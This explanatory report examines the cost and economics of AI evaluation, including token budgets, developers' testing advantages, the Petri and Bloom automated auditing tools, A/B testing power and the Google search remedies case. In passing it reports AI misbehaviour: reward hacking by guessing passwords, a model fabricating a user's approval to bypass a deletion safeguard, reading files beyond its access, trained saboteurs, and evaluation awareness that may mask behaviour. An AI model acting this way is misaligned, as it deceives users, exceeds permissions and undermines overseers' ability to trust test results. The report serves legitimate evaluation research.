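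Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. One reason, according to Tillman (2026) in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, is that early reasoning models benefited from more computation only up to roughly the most they had used per task in training, while some recent ones keep improving well past it. Outsiders don't know that maximum, so they can't easily predict where a model will stop improving. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that scores eventually flattened in every period studied, but generally at larger budgets in later periods.

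### What a poorer tester misses

In the average-cost formula, a higher cap raises the running cost c but doesn't change the fixed cost F. It therefore mostly favors developers with more money, though the logarithmic curve limits how much extra spending can raise scores. A tester that can spend 20 times as much per task gets 4.3 more doublings. At the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's example, that adds about 23 points, which is a large difference for a safety assessment but far less than a 20-fold increase in the score.

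A university could afford some of this testing. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt in the earlier study cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 in total, would cost about $3,550 per model, so testers who stop at 2.5 million tokens may do so more out of habit than because of cost. The newest tests can cost much more. According to AISI, one model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion would cost $1,200, and 355 such attempts would cost $426,000.

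A tester who can't afford that can still check whether the score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the token cap with the score at half the cap and divide the difference by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 1.25 million tokens and 43% at 2.5 million, the gain is about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain of less than one point as weak remaining growth. The calculation needs no extra runs, but it can't show where the curve will flatten.

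Smaller tests can also show which model is better. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive model generations apart from 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation took 535 runs capped at 50 million. They could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. It saved 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, but these consist of questions rather than long agent tasks, and the software saves less when the tester planned few repeats.

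A tester with a small budget can usually rank models and measure how they perform on short tasks, but won't find out whether the newest model can do a long task that no earlier model could.

### How long the gap lasts

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that expensive test results matter because the capabilities they reveal soon become cheap to use. Cottier estimated that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year, while the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Without the expensive tests, society learns what a model can do only when many people can already afford to use it that way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* makes a similar case for testing the upper limit of what agents can do, because its contributors expect abilities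 seen only in favourable conditions to spread.

The range from 9 to 900 is too wide to plan with, and it does not account for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly five to ten times a year, in line with the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. For example, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the total cost fell only about threefold. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, for a general index of AI performance, is a 73-fold fall per year, but it depends heavily on which models are included.

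If prices fall by a factor of r each year, a tester whose budget is G times too small has to wait ln(G)/ln(r) years to afford the same result.

| Budget too small by | Prices fall 5× a year | 10× a year | 73× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 20× | 22 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 100× | 34 months | 24 months | 13 months |

Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, so at Epoch AI's rates the delay is between 16 and 22 months. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models and that the fall in prices could slow, either of which would make the delay longer. In a more direct comparison on security tasks, AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

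Falling prices will therefore eventually let a poorer tester learn what any one model can do, but developers will have released newer models by then. Lower prices also make those capabilities affordable to everyone else, including people who would misuse them.

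## Where do large developers' testing advantages come from?

A developer testing its own model has several advantages over an outsider testing the same model. Only some of these advantages grow with the amount of testing. Part of the difference comes from economies of scale and scope. Another part comes from vertical integration, in which one company carries out successive stages of production (here, making a model and testing it) instead of buying from another company. The rest comes from privileged access, the ability to see or run something that outsiders can't buy.

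In the table, F is the fixed cost of a test suite and c is the cost of each run, as in the average-cost formula.

| Source of the advantage | Classification | Effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| Using one test suite on many models and checkpoints | Scale | Spreads F over more runs |
| Reusing test environments for training | Scope | Spreads F over two activities |
| Running one's own model at cost | Vertical integration | Lowers c |
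| Seeing weights, intermediate versions and unreleased models | Privileged access | None, but allows tests that outsiders can't run |
| Learning from customer use | Scope, protected by privileged access | Supplies test material as a by-product |
| Using strong models to write, run and grade tests | Mixed | Lowers F and the staff time per run |

### One test suite, many models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and gives some idea of the scale of internal testing. The company's broadest test of behaviour is an automated audit, in which one model puts the new model through simulated situations and another scores how the new model behaves. Staff wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions by hand. Each model goes through about 4,100 sessions, and a session can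 contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic used the same scenarios to compare Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which produced about 16,400 sessions in total.

Writing the scenarios is a fixed cost, so the cost per model falls as a developer tests more models, which is an economy of scale in the strict sense. If each of the 2,100 scenarios took two hours to write at $100 an hour (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no figure), the whole set would have cost $420,000. That comes to $105,000 per model for four models, or $10,500 per version for 40 versions. An evaluator that wrote its own set and tested one model would pay the full $420,000.

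Developers can also spread the cost of a test over checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. For example, Anthropic ran an automated cheating detector on samples from every step of Mythos 5.1's training. But most results in the system card come from the final version, so the card is weaker evidence that developers run their whole test suite on every checkpoint.

The fixed cost also recurs as developers add scenarios. Anthropic's audit had about 700 scenarios in January 2026, when *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used its production settings. The count for Claude Mythos Preview in April was about 1,150, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method. By September the count had tripled from January to about 2,100. At the assumed rate, the additional scenarios, about 1,400 in eight months,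 cost about $280,000.

The benefits of this kind of saving don't have to go to a large company. Hugging Face gives the example of NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for small neural network designs. Training the networks took more than 100 years of chip time, but it only had to be done once. Because the results are public, any researcher comparing methods for finding good designs can look them up instead of using between one and more than 100 chip-hours for each comparison.

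### Tests that become training tasks

A developer can turn a test made up of a simulated computer, a task and an automatic grader into a training environment by using the grade as a reward and adjusting the model to earn more of it. The system card describes how testing and training inform each other. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate computers, Anthropic's staff noticed that some environments showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. The model earned rewards for guessing common passwords. Staff then built an evaluation from environments without this flaw, and every Claude model they tried still looked for credentials in all of its runs. They next audited the full set of computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an obvious way to cheat. Anthropic removed those from future training runs and added new ones that discourage the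 behaviour. An outside tester could have discovered the password guessing, but couldn't have traced it to the training environments or removed them.

Developers can reuse only some of their work across training and testing, because a model that has practised on a test will score well on it whether or not it has learned the general skill. Anthropic therefore keeps its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, separate from training. Unless it notes otherwise, the two don't share software, prompts or detailed scenario designs. For these tests, the remaining economy of scope comes from shared staff knowledge and computing infrastructure, which is a useful saving but smaller than using every task for both training and testing would bring.

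### Running a model at cost

Suppose that an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks, repeats each five times and allows 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its full budget, the total is

100 × 5 × 50 million = 25 billion tokens

A test that uses 25 billion tokens costs an outsider $250,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If serving the model costs its developer 40% of that price, the developer pays $100,000 for the same test and saves $150,000.

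This saving comes from owning the model, because the developer doesn't pay its own profit margin. It is large, but it isn't an economy of scale. If testing has a fixed cost F and each run costs an outsider c, the average cost over q runs is F/q + c for the outsider and F/q + 0.4c for the developer. The gap is 0.6c whether q is one or a million. A start-up that tests its own small model once gets the same proportional saving if its costs and prices have the same ratio. A bank that tests the developer's model every day gets none of it, unless it negotiates a discount.

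The $10 figure is a round number. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $40 per million output tokens, which it writes. Those prices average $10 if one token in 16 is output. Agents read far more than they write because the scaffold resends the record of earlier steps at each new step. Developers also often charge much less for text the model has already processed. AISI's most expensive attempts with 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, or about $1.20 per million tokens. At that price, the outsider would pay $30,000 and the developer $12,000. The ratio between them is the same, but far more outsiders could afford the test.

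The developer's saving also depends on having spare computing capacity. If customers would have bought all the capacity that the test used, the developer gives up $250,000 of sales to run it, and its real cost is the same as the outsider's. Scale can lower the cost of testing indirectly, since a company with many customers may serve each token more cheaply by keeping its chips busy. But that economy of scale would come from serving customers, and running more tests would add little to it.

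A developer also doesn't get the saving when it tests a rival's model. Anthropic usually takes rivals' scores from the rivals' publications or public leaderboards, but sometimes runs the tests itself.

### Weights, checkpoints and unreleased models

Some tests require access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so people without that access can't run them however much they spend. Anyone who holds the weights can examine what happens inside the model as it works. Anthropic used such methods to look for signs that Mythos 5.1 was treating a scenario as a test even when its output didn't mention this.

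Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks safeguards. When an ordinary model refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns little about whether it could have carried the request out. In a test that simulated an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic could at least test for this capability, though it called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated. In some audit sessions, the investigator also wrote part of the new model's private reasoning and let the model continue from there, which paying customers can't do.

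A developer's access to its own model doesn't depend on the developer's size. A company with ten employees has complete access to its own model, while OpenAI has no such access to Anthropic's. Developers can share this access, as Anthropic does when it gives outside evaluators versions of its models with and without safety training.

### Records of use

Anthropic monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them. In one case, the software required the user's explicit approval before deleting something, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written. Anthropic found attempts like this to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

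Finding such rare behaviour takes a lot of data. If a fault occurs independently with probability p each time, the number of completions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n ≈ ln(20)/p

For a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a developer needs a sample of about 30,000 if the fault's rate is one in 10,000, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. A sample of 4,100 would have only a 34% chance of catching the one-in-10,000 fault. Audit sessions should do better than this because testers design them to provoke bad behaviour, but testers have to think of the right provocation first, and ordinary users come up with situations that no tester imagined.

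Anthropic also uses records of its staff's sessions with models to improve its tests. Some of its audit scenarios start from real sessions in which a model did something destructive or reckless, and the investigator explores how the session might continue. Anthropic does this sparingly, because a transcript from one model may not reflect how its successor would have acted.

Large developers' advantage from usage records is mainly an economy of scope, because people produce the records while using the systems for other work. Developers also have privileged access to these records, which outsiders lack. Having more users helps too, because more use exposes more rare faults and spreads the cost of the monitoring software. Customers provide far more use than staff do, and they also make A/B tests possible.

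### How Petri and Bloom automate testing

Testers used to build behavioural evaluations by hand, writing the cases, simulating the environment, running the model and reading the results. Anthropic has released two tools that use other models to automate much of this work.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, explores a model's behaviour broadly. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to try. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and supplies the results of any tools the tested model calls. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse. In the first release, Anthropic applied 111 seeds to 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger exercise with 181 seeds and two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts per model.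 Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model.

Bloom measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
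3. It runs the scenarios, playing the user and the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a further model summarises the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues designed and generated evaluations of four behaviours, including sabotage and validating users' delusions, in only a few days. They ran each evaluation 300 times on each of 16 models, for a total of 19,200 runs. Their main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

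Automation of this kind could weaken economies of scale by lowering fixed costs. If models cut the cost of building the invented $5 million suite to $500,000, its minimum efficient scale would fall from 1,000 runs to 100. But each run now needs an auditor and a judge as well as the model under test. A developer that uses its own models for all three roles gets them at cost, so automation increases the advantage of vertical integration even as it reduces the advantage of scale.

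The effect will be smaller for tests of ability. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom suits subjective behaviour better than questions with objectively correct answers, because the judge may not be capable enough to tell whether, for example, code works or a long mathematical solution is right. Tests of ability still need reliable graders and often experts to write them.

### Do the scores agree with human judgement?

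To check Bloom's judges, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, these figures are imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1. Both figures are probably also too high, because the team had refined its instructions by studying those two models' mistakes.

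In a second check, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to show one of ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or steadily increasing peppiness, and hid the instruction from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

The model used to run a Bloom test can greatly affect the result. With GPT-5 playing the user, the peppy model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, while the gap was about six points with other models. In a study of whether models favour themselves, changing how long the evaluator reasoned also changed the models' ranking, although Sonnet 4.5 always ranked as least biased. An organisation that runs Bloom once with whichever model it can afford may therefore get a misleading result.

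The most informative comparison between Petri and a human auditor comes from Treutlein and colleagues. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri's automated audit on its own exposed one of the three sabotaging models. A researcher who then read the most suspicious transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

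The judge had scored most individual transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If five of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.02, which nobody would notice. All five models also misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. Treutlein and colleagues note that the audit would have found the saboteurs unaided if the harmless models had behaved as well as a released one.

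So the judges are good enough to decide which transcripts a person should read, but their averages can't yet replace the reading.

### What public release gives away

Both tools are free, so outsiders no longer have to pay for the software. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by running them with the instructions and scaffold of a real product.

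Anthropic released only part of its audit to the public. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation for the public tool, lists over 170 built-in scenarios, called seeds, while Anthropic's September audit used roughly 2,100 scenarios. The internal version can also use copies of Anthropic's own code and records of staff sessions. One of its two investigators was a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

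Publishing the remaining scenarios would narrow the gap, but it might also make them less useful as tests. Gupta and colleagues expect that models could become better at recognising Bloom's tests if the tests end up in future training data. Private scenarios stay useful for longer, which favours organisations that can afford to write their own.

Outsiders who automate their tests may also depend on the companies they are testing. An evaluator that uses Claude to test Claude models and grade the results has to pay Anthropic and trust that Claude grades its own family of models fairly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Using judges from three companies, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0, reduces this risk but means paying for three judges.

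### What size does not improve

Expert time remains scarce. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts and experts read hundreds of them, perhaps one in a hundred. Anthropic describes the labour only as "many person-days". Writing good scenarios also takes time, and Anthropic's team reports spending most of that time thinking of behaviours worth testing. A large company can hire more experts, but the cost per expert does not fall as it hires more.

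A large stock of tests can become a burden. Anthropic used older models to check its computer-use environments for ways to cheat, but those models weren't capable enough to find them all. It later improved the checking process but didn't recheck the older environments, which left many flawed ones in use.

Extra runs reduce random error, but they don't correct the bias that arises when a model recognises the test. If a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases but only 1% of tests, testers running 4,100 sessions would estimate a rate of about 1%, plus or minus 0.3 points. With 41,000 sessions, the estimate would still be about 1%, but the margin would shrink to 0.1 points, making testers more confident in the wrong number.

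Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure shows a serious problem, but Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

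More realistic tests can make models less likely to suspect they are being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. These changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But they also made the temptations to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them, so the test no longer measured how those models would respond to them.

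Large developers still have an interest in releasing their products, as OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed. Anthropic has been fairly open about its failures, but outsiders caught some of them first. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 use a compiler to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed it.

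## Do more experiments make a developer's products better?

Large developers can afford far more development experiments and A/B tests than their rivals, but it is hard to show how much these improve their products. The most detailed evidence comes from search engines and shopping sites, where companies were running A/B tests long before ChatGPT.

### Research experiments

Most of a developer's research compute goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found this for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

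| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Spent on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate what the final runs cost. They started from the number of arithmetic operations that each model's training required, mostly taken from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars:

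cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $6.7 million. Companies pay for research months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the year that began one quarter later.

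These estimates could be far off. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which together make the highest cost almost five times the lowest. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, they give utilisation as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside computing providers, not its own hardware.

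The OpenAI figure is based on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter of the year. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the period was three years, the total rises to $6 billion and the share spent on final runs falls to 8%. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost of the final runs, at about $390 million out of $480 million. That estimate uses the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the model's training, which were 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

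The main conclusion still holds, because the final runs would take less than half of the research compute even if they cost twice the central estimate at every company. The rest includes experiments, but also generating training data, basic research and training models that the companies never released, and Denain and Wu can't separate these from the experiments. They also measure spending rather than computation. Chips are idle more often during research than during a final run, so research accounts for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

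Outside the final runs, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. This shows a large difference in wealth, but not economies of scale. If every developer had to pay for the same experiments before it could train a good model, that fixed cost would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of OpenAI's. But Z.ai and MiniMax spent a somewhat smaller share of their budgets outside their final runs than OpenAI did. They may run fewer experiments, or they may save money by imitating the leaders. The figures also don't show how much OpenAI's models gained from the additional $4 billion.

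### How many users an A/B test needs

Researchers know much more about what live experiments achieve. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a simple formula for the number of users who must see each version in an A/B test:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

This is the formula for comparing two agents on a benchmark, with the constants rounded to 16. Here σ measures the variation between users, and δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect.

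Suppose 5% of a website's visitors buy something. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, σ² equals p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 here. A 1% relative improvement would raise the rate from 5% to 5.05%, so δ is 0.0005 and each version needs about 3 million users. With 50,000 users per version, the company can detect only relative changes of about 8% or more, such as a rise from 5% to 5.4%.

| Users per version | Smallest detectable change if 5% of users act | If 50% of users act |
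|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| 500,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 million | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 30 million | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 300 million | 0.1% | 0.02% |

A company with 100 times as many users can detect changes a tenth of the size. This matters because most improvements to established products are tiny. Kohavi and colleagues report that changes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, rarely have an effect of more than 0.3%. Across 1,001 tests on a third-party analytics platform, the median effect was 0.1%. To detect a 0.3% change in a 5% purchase rate, a company needs about 34 million users per version. A smaller rival can make the same change, but it has to guess whether the change helps.

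Small gains from experiments can add up. Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, which implies about 20 successes, or one experiment in 12. Without tests, the team would have had trouble telling those 20 changes from the other 230.

Experiments that are too small can also mislead. In 2023 a marketing journal published an A/B test of 919 visits in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison at SeaWorld Orlando and on two Norwegian shopping sites, with between 1.9 million and 2.9 million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

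A theme park can run an A/B test with millions of users, but it cannot run many one after another, because the test took six weeks at SeaWorld and 16 weeks at the Norwegian sites. Microsoft runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year. Large companies run that many partly by putting the same users into many tests at once.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

A developer with a fixed number of users can run a few precise tests or many imprecise ones. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) worked out in *A/B Testing* when each choice is better, and the answer affects how large a company must be to benefit from experiments.

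In their model, a company has a list of ideas for its product. Each idea has a true quality Δ, positive or negative, which the company doesn't know. It does know how quality varies across ideas in general. A test on n users gives an estimate of Δ with random error, and the error has variance σ²/n. The company then combines the estimate with its prior knowledge to get its best guess of the idea's quality, P, and adopts the idea if P is positive. The value of the data is the average gain from deciding with the test minus the gain from deciding without it:

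f(n) = E[max(P, 0)] − max(E[Δ], 0)

Suppose a company has an idea with a 40% chance of improving its product by one point and a 60% chance of making it one point worse. Without a test, the company should reject the idea and gain nothing. With a perfect test, it would adopt the idea only when it was good and gain 0.4 points on average, so the test is worth 0.4 points. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.2 points. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a favourable result the idea is more likely to be bad than good.

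In cases like this one, a small test has almost no value because it never changes the decision. Experiments then have a minimum efficient scale, and a company with too few users to reach it has little reason to run them. The best strategy is to choose the most promising ideas and test each on many people.

The conclusion reverses if a few ideas are far better than the rest, and the company should then run many small tests. Suppose one idea in 1,000 improves the product by 100 points. Even a small, crude test would detect it, and finding it matters more than working out which ordinary ideas are good.

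The dividing line depends on how quickly large effects become rare. Let the chance that an idea's effect exceeds x fall in proportion to x^−α when x is large. A low α means fat tails, in other words more extreme successes and failures. Azevedo and colleagues give a short argument for how the value of a small test then grows with n. The typical error in a test is σ/√n, and the company can recognise only those ideas whose gains are several times larger. Adding up the gains from all ideas above that threshold gives a total that is roughly proportional to

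n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is above 3, doubling the number of users in a small test more than doubles its value, because the exponent is above 1. If α is below 3, each additional user adds less value than the one before.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from about 1,505 experiments at Bing. A typical experiment tested an idea for a week on about 20 million users. They measured quality mainly by the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Their estimates of α were between 1 and 2, well below the dividing line. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a value of about 1.31 and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay too.

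If a company divides its N users equally among I ideas, the total value of its tests is proportional to I × (N/I)^((α − 1)/2), which gives a rough idea of how much a smaller rival loses.

| Rival's resources compared with the leader's | Value of its tests if α is 1.31 | If α is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the users, same number of ideas | 90% | 71% |
| 10% of the users, same number of ideas | 70% | 32% |
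| 1% of the users, same number of ideas | 49% | 10% |
| Same number of users, 10% of the ideas | 14% | 32% |
| 10% of the users and 10% of the ideas | 10% | 10% |

When α is 1.31, a company that loses nine-tenths of its users loses 30% of the value of its tests, while one that loses nine-tenths of its ideas loses 86%. With very fat tails, a rival therefore needs fewer users, but testing more ideas still gives a company an advantage. A company with more engineers probably has more ideas to test, but it also has to pay those engineers, so its advantage would come mostly from its budget and not from a lower cost per idea.

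Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's average test was larger than it needed to be. Bing could run 20% more experiments if it stopped screening out ideas beforehand, and they expected the gains to rise almost in proportion. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 17% more value for 20% more ideas with the same users.

The 49% is the least reliable figure in the table. For a rival with 1% of Bing's users, the standard error of a test would be about 0.22%, so only gains of around 1% or more would be detectable. Under the fitted distribution, about one idea in 6,000 produces a gain that large, and 1,505 experiments are too few to check that rate. The estimate for a rival with a tenth of Bing's users is more reliable because the standard error would be about 0.07%, small enough to detect a 0.3% gain.

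Software faults can also produce extreme results that look like the effects of unusually good or bad ideas. Azevedo and colleagues chose their data to limit this problem and warn against applying their estimates to newer or smaller products. The same faults make experiments harder for companies without specialist staff. For example, many off-the-shelf testing tools redirect users to the new version of a page but not to the old one, so the new version loads more slowly and looks worse than it is.

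### Scale in the Google search case

*United States v. Google* is the most thorough public examination of whether users give a technology company a lasting advantage. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. In his ruling on remedies, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta explained what Google gained from the resulting traffic.

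The court found that people enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking systems uses 13 months of data on queries and clicks, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much. The advantage is greatest for rare queries. In one week's sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. If people have entered a query before, the search engine has a record of which results they clicked, and a smaller engine often has to answer without one.

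Experiments play only a small part in these findings. The court listed "large-format experiments" for developing new features among Google's uses of its data, along with choosing which pages to visit, keeping results current and ranking them. Most of the advantage the court described comes from recording ordinary use, which is an economy of scope between serving customers and improving the product. Google also didn't gain all of that traffic by having a better product, since half of all US queries went through access points covered by the contracts that the court found unlawful. The court did not calculate how much of Google's scale was due to the contracts, and held that it didn't need to.

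More data may improve a large search engine only modestly. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing results that users click from 23.5% to 24.8%. In what they called a more speculative exercise, they estimated that this would shift market share by roughly 1%. The court gave their study limited weight because it covered only desktop computers, where Bing was already about as good as Google. On mobile devices, Bing had 1.3% of queries and Google about 95%, so the same data might help Bing more there. The court also cited expert testimony that smaller engines would improve fastest.

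The plaintiffs, the US Department of Justice and a group of states, wanted Google to share a wide range of data with rivals. They argued that this would let rivals improve their existing services and build new ones. Google's economist replied that sharing would weaken everyone's incentive to innovate, because Google would lose part of the return on its work and rivals could rely on that work instead of innovating themselves. The plaintiffs' economist expected stronger competition to push Google to innovate more. The court accepted the case for sharing but required Google to share fewer kinds of data than the plaintiffs had requested.

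| Data | What the plaintiffs asked for | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Page addresses and many ranking signals, updated periodically | One snapshot of page addresses, crawl dates, spam scores and device information |
| Queries and clicks behind two ranking systems | Periodic copies | At least two copies, up to a limit to be set later |
| Users' data for training Google's AI models | Periodic copies | Nothing |
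| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts | Periodic copies | Nothing |
| Advertising data | Periodic copies | Nothing |

AI companies as well as search engines can apply for the data if they plan to compete with Google's search business. The list doesn't include the results of Google's experiments, and a rival can't reconstruct them from click records, which show how people responded to Google's pages but not how they would have responded to the rival's new design. The order therefore shares some of what Google learned from its users, but it doesn't give anyone else a user base for A/B tests.

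Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to postpone the data sharing, arguing that it would expose trade secrets that Google could not recover if it won the appeal (The Star, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). Mehta refused in May. The sharing was still months away, and the Department of Justice must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again for a postponement (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The government has also appealed, and wants the appeals court to have the lower court consider harsher remedies (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

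### How much carries over to chatbots

The court also considered whether Google's advantage in search gave it better AI products. If it did, Google's chatbot, Gemini, should have benefited more than any other. The court found that Google does not use queries and clicks to train the base models behind Gemini. Google had considered doing so but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. Google's search team does use some search data to adapt a model that writes summaries above the search results, but the plaintiffs did not show what kind of data this was or how much it helped. On factual accuracy and other technical tests, the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over rival chatbots.

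The ruling is useful evidence against assuming that a large user base in one product improves another. It doesn't settle whether a large chatbot gains from its own users, because the plaintiffs' claim concerned search data and the court decided only that they had not proved it on the evidence of 2025.

Search data could still help chatbots that look up current information on the web. An OpenAI witness estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on uncommon queries. OpenAI was building its own search index and aimed to answer 80% of queries with it. The rest are much harder to answer because they require obscure sources that a newcomer may not know exist. The witness said Google's index data would help OpenAI build a better product faster. The findings about search probably apply quite well to this kind of lookup.

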